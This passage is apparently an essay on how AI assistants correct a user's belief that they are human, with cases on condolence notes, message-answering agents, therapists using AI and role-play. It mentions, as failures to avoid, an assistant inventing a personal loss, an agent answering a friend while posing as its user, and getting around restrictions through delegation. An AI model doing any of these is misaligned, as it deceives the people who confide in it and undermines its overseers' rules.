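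A sensible test for whether to correct a user is whether the mistaken belief could affect what they confide or do next. The man who asks about the shift may be hurrying to finish his story, or may hope to speak to the same counselor tomorrow. The assistant can correct him while answering: "I'm an AI, so I don't have a shift to finish. Take your time." This tells him the truth without making him feel he has been caught in an error. If he then seems shaken, the assistant should let him talk about that before returning to his problem.

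Most users know they are talking to an AI and may find repeated reminders patronizing, or painful if they are lonely. This is a good reason not to interrupt everyone on a schedule, but it doesn't justify silence when someone shows clear signs of thinking they are talking to a person. The assistant also shouldn't assume that a notice at the top of the screen has corrected the mistake. Thongbue Wongbandue's chat had such a notice, and he still set off to meet the chatbot, Billie.

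### An earlier reply implied a human life

If an assistant has written "When I lost my father, walking helped me" to someone in mourning, it should withdraw this invented experience in its next message: "I said that I'd lost my father. That wasn't true. I'm an AI, and I shouldn't have said it." It should then explain that a walk may still be worth trying, but that the suggestion didn't come from someone who had been through the same thing.

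Some human-sounding phrases need no correction. OpenAI's 2025 Spec allowed natural answers to pleasantries such as "How are you?" if they were unlikely to make the user think the model was human. In one of its examples, a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, and a good reply opens with "I'm really sorry". The assistant could offer this conventional sympathy but couldn't assure him that she would forgive him, because OpenAI prohibited even white lies.

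Claims about feelings are harder to correct because it is not settled whether an AI could have any. The 2025 Spec told models not to state confidently that they were or weren't conscious. An assistant that has written "I cried when I read your message" should take this back, since it can't cry, but it needn't add that it feels nothing. Someone who wanted comfort a moment ago is unlikely to want a discussion of machine consciousness, though the assistant can discuss it if asked.

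Sometimes the assistant can't see the earlier reply, for example because it was in another conversation. If a user writes "You told me you'd been divorced too", the assistant can still say that it is an AI and has never been married, so if it did say that, the statement was false.

Correcting a small phrase could disrupt a conversation with someone who is barely coping. They might spend the next half hour wondering what else was false, when they need to talk about getting through the night. The assistant can reduce this risk by keeping the correction to a sentence or two and going straight back to what the user was saying. In an emergency, it can ask about safety first, but it should correct the false impression in the same message if the user might be relying on a human to help. Waiting until the user feels better is also risky, because by then they may have confided much more in the mistaken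 belief that the assistant had suffered a similar loss.

### A condolence note to send as one's own

A user may ask an AI assistant to write a condolence note to a colleague whose mother has died. The user may be writing in a second language or afraid of saying the wrong thing, and people have long used printed verses and borrowed phrases in such notes. But the colleague may read the note as evidence that the user thought about him and worked out what to say. He isn't part of the conversation with the assistant, so he can't say whether he minds its help.

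Askell and Carlsmith distinguish people whose instructions Claude should follow, here the user, from people whose interests it should only take into account, here the colleague. OpenAI's 2025 Spec said that models shouldn't mislead third parties by default, but it evidently didn't treat every ghostwritten message as deceptive. In one of its examples, a user wants help with a Valentine's Day card for her husband. The preferred response asks what tone she wants and whether she would like to mention any special memories or qualities, while the bad response is a generic love letter.

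The same approach works for condolences. The assistant can ask one question, such as whether the user ever met the colleague's mother or remembers something he said about her, and build a short note around the answer. The colleague receives something that came from the user, even if the AI arranged the words. This is close to what Avery said she would have accepted from her boyfriend. If the user has nothing to add and wants a few decent lines, the assistant should write them. It doesn't need to label them or lecture the user about authenticity.

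The assistant should be more careful about the facts in the note. It shouldn't invent a memory of the dead woman, or write that the user has been thinking of the family all week unless the user says so. If the colleague later asks whether AI wrote the note and the user wants help denying it, the assistant should decline and offer to help with an honest answer. A therapist who asks for a message to a client is in a different position, because professional duties may require disclosure or, in some places, forbid the message.

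This approach is weak because it leaves the decision about disclosure to the user, who gains most from silence. An assistant may also write notes like this for many people, and recipients may gradually stop trusting sincere letters from anyone. A mandatory label would address that worry, but users could easily delete it, and only the honest ones who kept it would be at a disadvantage. Asking the user for a real memory protects the recipient better than a label would, although it doesn't give him a say.

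### An agent that answers personal messages

An AI agent can read and answer messages for its user. Suppose Priya has given an agent access to her phone, and her friend Sam writes, "The scan is on Friday and I'm terrified." If the agent answers in Priya's name without showing her the message, Sam is confiding in an AI while believing that he is talking to Priya, who doesn't know that he is frightened.

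The agent can confirm a dinner time if Priya has authorized that, but it should leave Sam's message for her and tell her it is waiting. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, models were to seek confirmation for actions that went beyond what a request clearly implied. If the action was sensitive or irreversible, they were also to make clear what information they would send and to whom. Priya's request to "keep up with my messages" doesn't clearly imply that the agent may comfort her friends.

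If Sam writes that he might hurt himself, the agent should alert Priya as urgently as it can and reply to him as itself: "This is Priya's AI assistant. She hasn't seen your message yet, and I'm trying to reach her. If you're in danger, please call emergency services now." When Priya sets up the agent, she should decide whether it may send such a message, because there may be no chance to ask her once Sam needs it.

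If Sam also asks, "Is this really you?", the agent must not answer yes, and it shouldn't pass the task to another program that will. The Anthropic rule that Mowshowitz quotes protects "a user" who asks. Sam isn't the agent's user, but the reason for the rule applies equally to him. Mowshowitz also reports that under the October 2026 Spec, models should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

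Priya might reasonably object that these are her messages and that secretaries have long answered letters for their employers. She might also not want Sam to know that she uses an agent. Her control over her messages gives her the right to ignore Sam, or to have the agent tell him that she will reply later. It less clearly gives her the right to have him confide his fears to a machine he thinks is her. The agent should also protect her privacy, for instance by not telling Sam where she is or what else is in her messages.

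This arrangement makes the agent less convenient, because Priya still has to answer the difficult messages herself. If she wants help, the agent can draft a reply for her to edit and send, which makes the case similar to that of the condolence note.

### After someone else has used AI

A user may turn to an assistant after discovering that a therapist or friend used one. "My therapist has been using ChatGPT on me," she writes. "Was any of it real?" The assistant doesn't know, and it shouldn't guess to comfort her. If all she has is a message that sounds artificial, it should tell her that style is poor evidence. OpenAI's 2025 Spec told models to express uncertainty whenever it should affect what the user does, and here it might affect whether she ends a relationship, as when Ella let a friendship go over a suspicion she never checked.

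The assistant can take her hurt seriously without agreeing that the therapist betrayed her or explaining that AI is often helpful. It can then help her separate what she knows from what she fears. She might want to ask the therapist which messages an AI wrote, whether the AI was given anything she said in a session, and if so, which company received it. She doesn't have to ask right away or decide today whether to go back.

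If the user asks for a message confronting her therapist about using AI to draft messages, the assistant could offer a list of points rather than a finished text. She is entitled to a full draft if she still wants one, but she may prefer to be told before she sends it that using AI to write this complaint could be awkward.

An AI is in an awkward position when it comforts someone who has just been hurt by AI comfort, and its developer has a commercial interest in her concluding that such tools are harmless. So the assistant should make sure she knows that it is an AI too, and offer to stick to practical questions if she would rather talk to a person about the rest. But it shouldn't push her away. If she has just lost confidence in her therapist, she may have few other people to ask, and she chose this conversation knowing that it was with an AI.

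### A role-play without reminders

A man asks an assistant to play Elena, a ship's doctor, and to stop reminding him that she isn't real. He knows she is an AI character, so Elena can talk about her childhood in Lisbon without deceiving him. OpenAI's 2025 Spec applied similar reasoning to a user who asked for made-up statistics for a satirical article, where nobody expects the truth. If another character in the story asks Elena whether she is human, she can say yes.

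The assistant should therefore respect his request as far as the law allows. Some laws require companion chatbots to remind users periodically that they are AI, whatever the user prefers. Agreeing at the start on a phrase that takes them out of the story would help him ask a serious question without ambiguity. The assistant should also respond to clear signs that he has stopped playing, even if he doesn't use the phrase. He might ask for an address so he can visit, plan to send money, or write in a changed tone, "I need to know if you're really there."

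At that point the assistant can briefly step out of character and say, "I'm stepping out of the story for a moment. I'm an AI, and there's no Elena you could visit." If he says he knew this and was only planning the next scene, they can carry on. A thriller may well include an address and a suitcase full of money, so the assistant will sometimes interrupt unnecessarily.

He could complain that he made an informed choice as an adult, and that an assistant that breaks the story on a hunch is treating him like a child. That is a strong objection, and it is why a stray affectionate remark shouldn't be enough for the assistant to interrupt. But he knew Elena was fictional when he asked not to be told. Volpato and colleagues' findings suggest that warm, personalized language can make this harder to keep in mind, and a role-play may go on for months. If he comes to believe Elena is real, he no longer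 has the knowledge that made his consent meaningful. If he sincerely asks for the truth, he also withdraws his earlier request.
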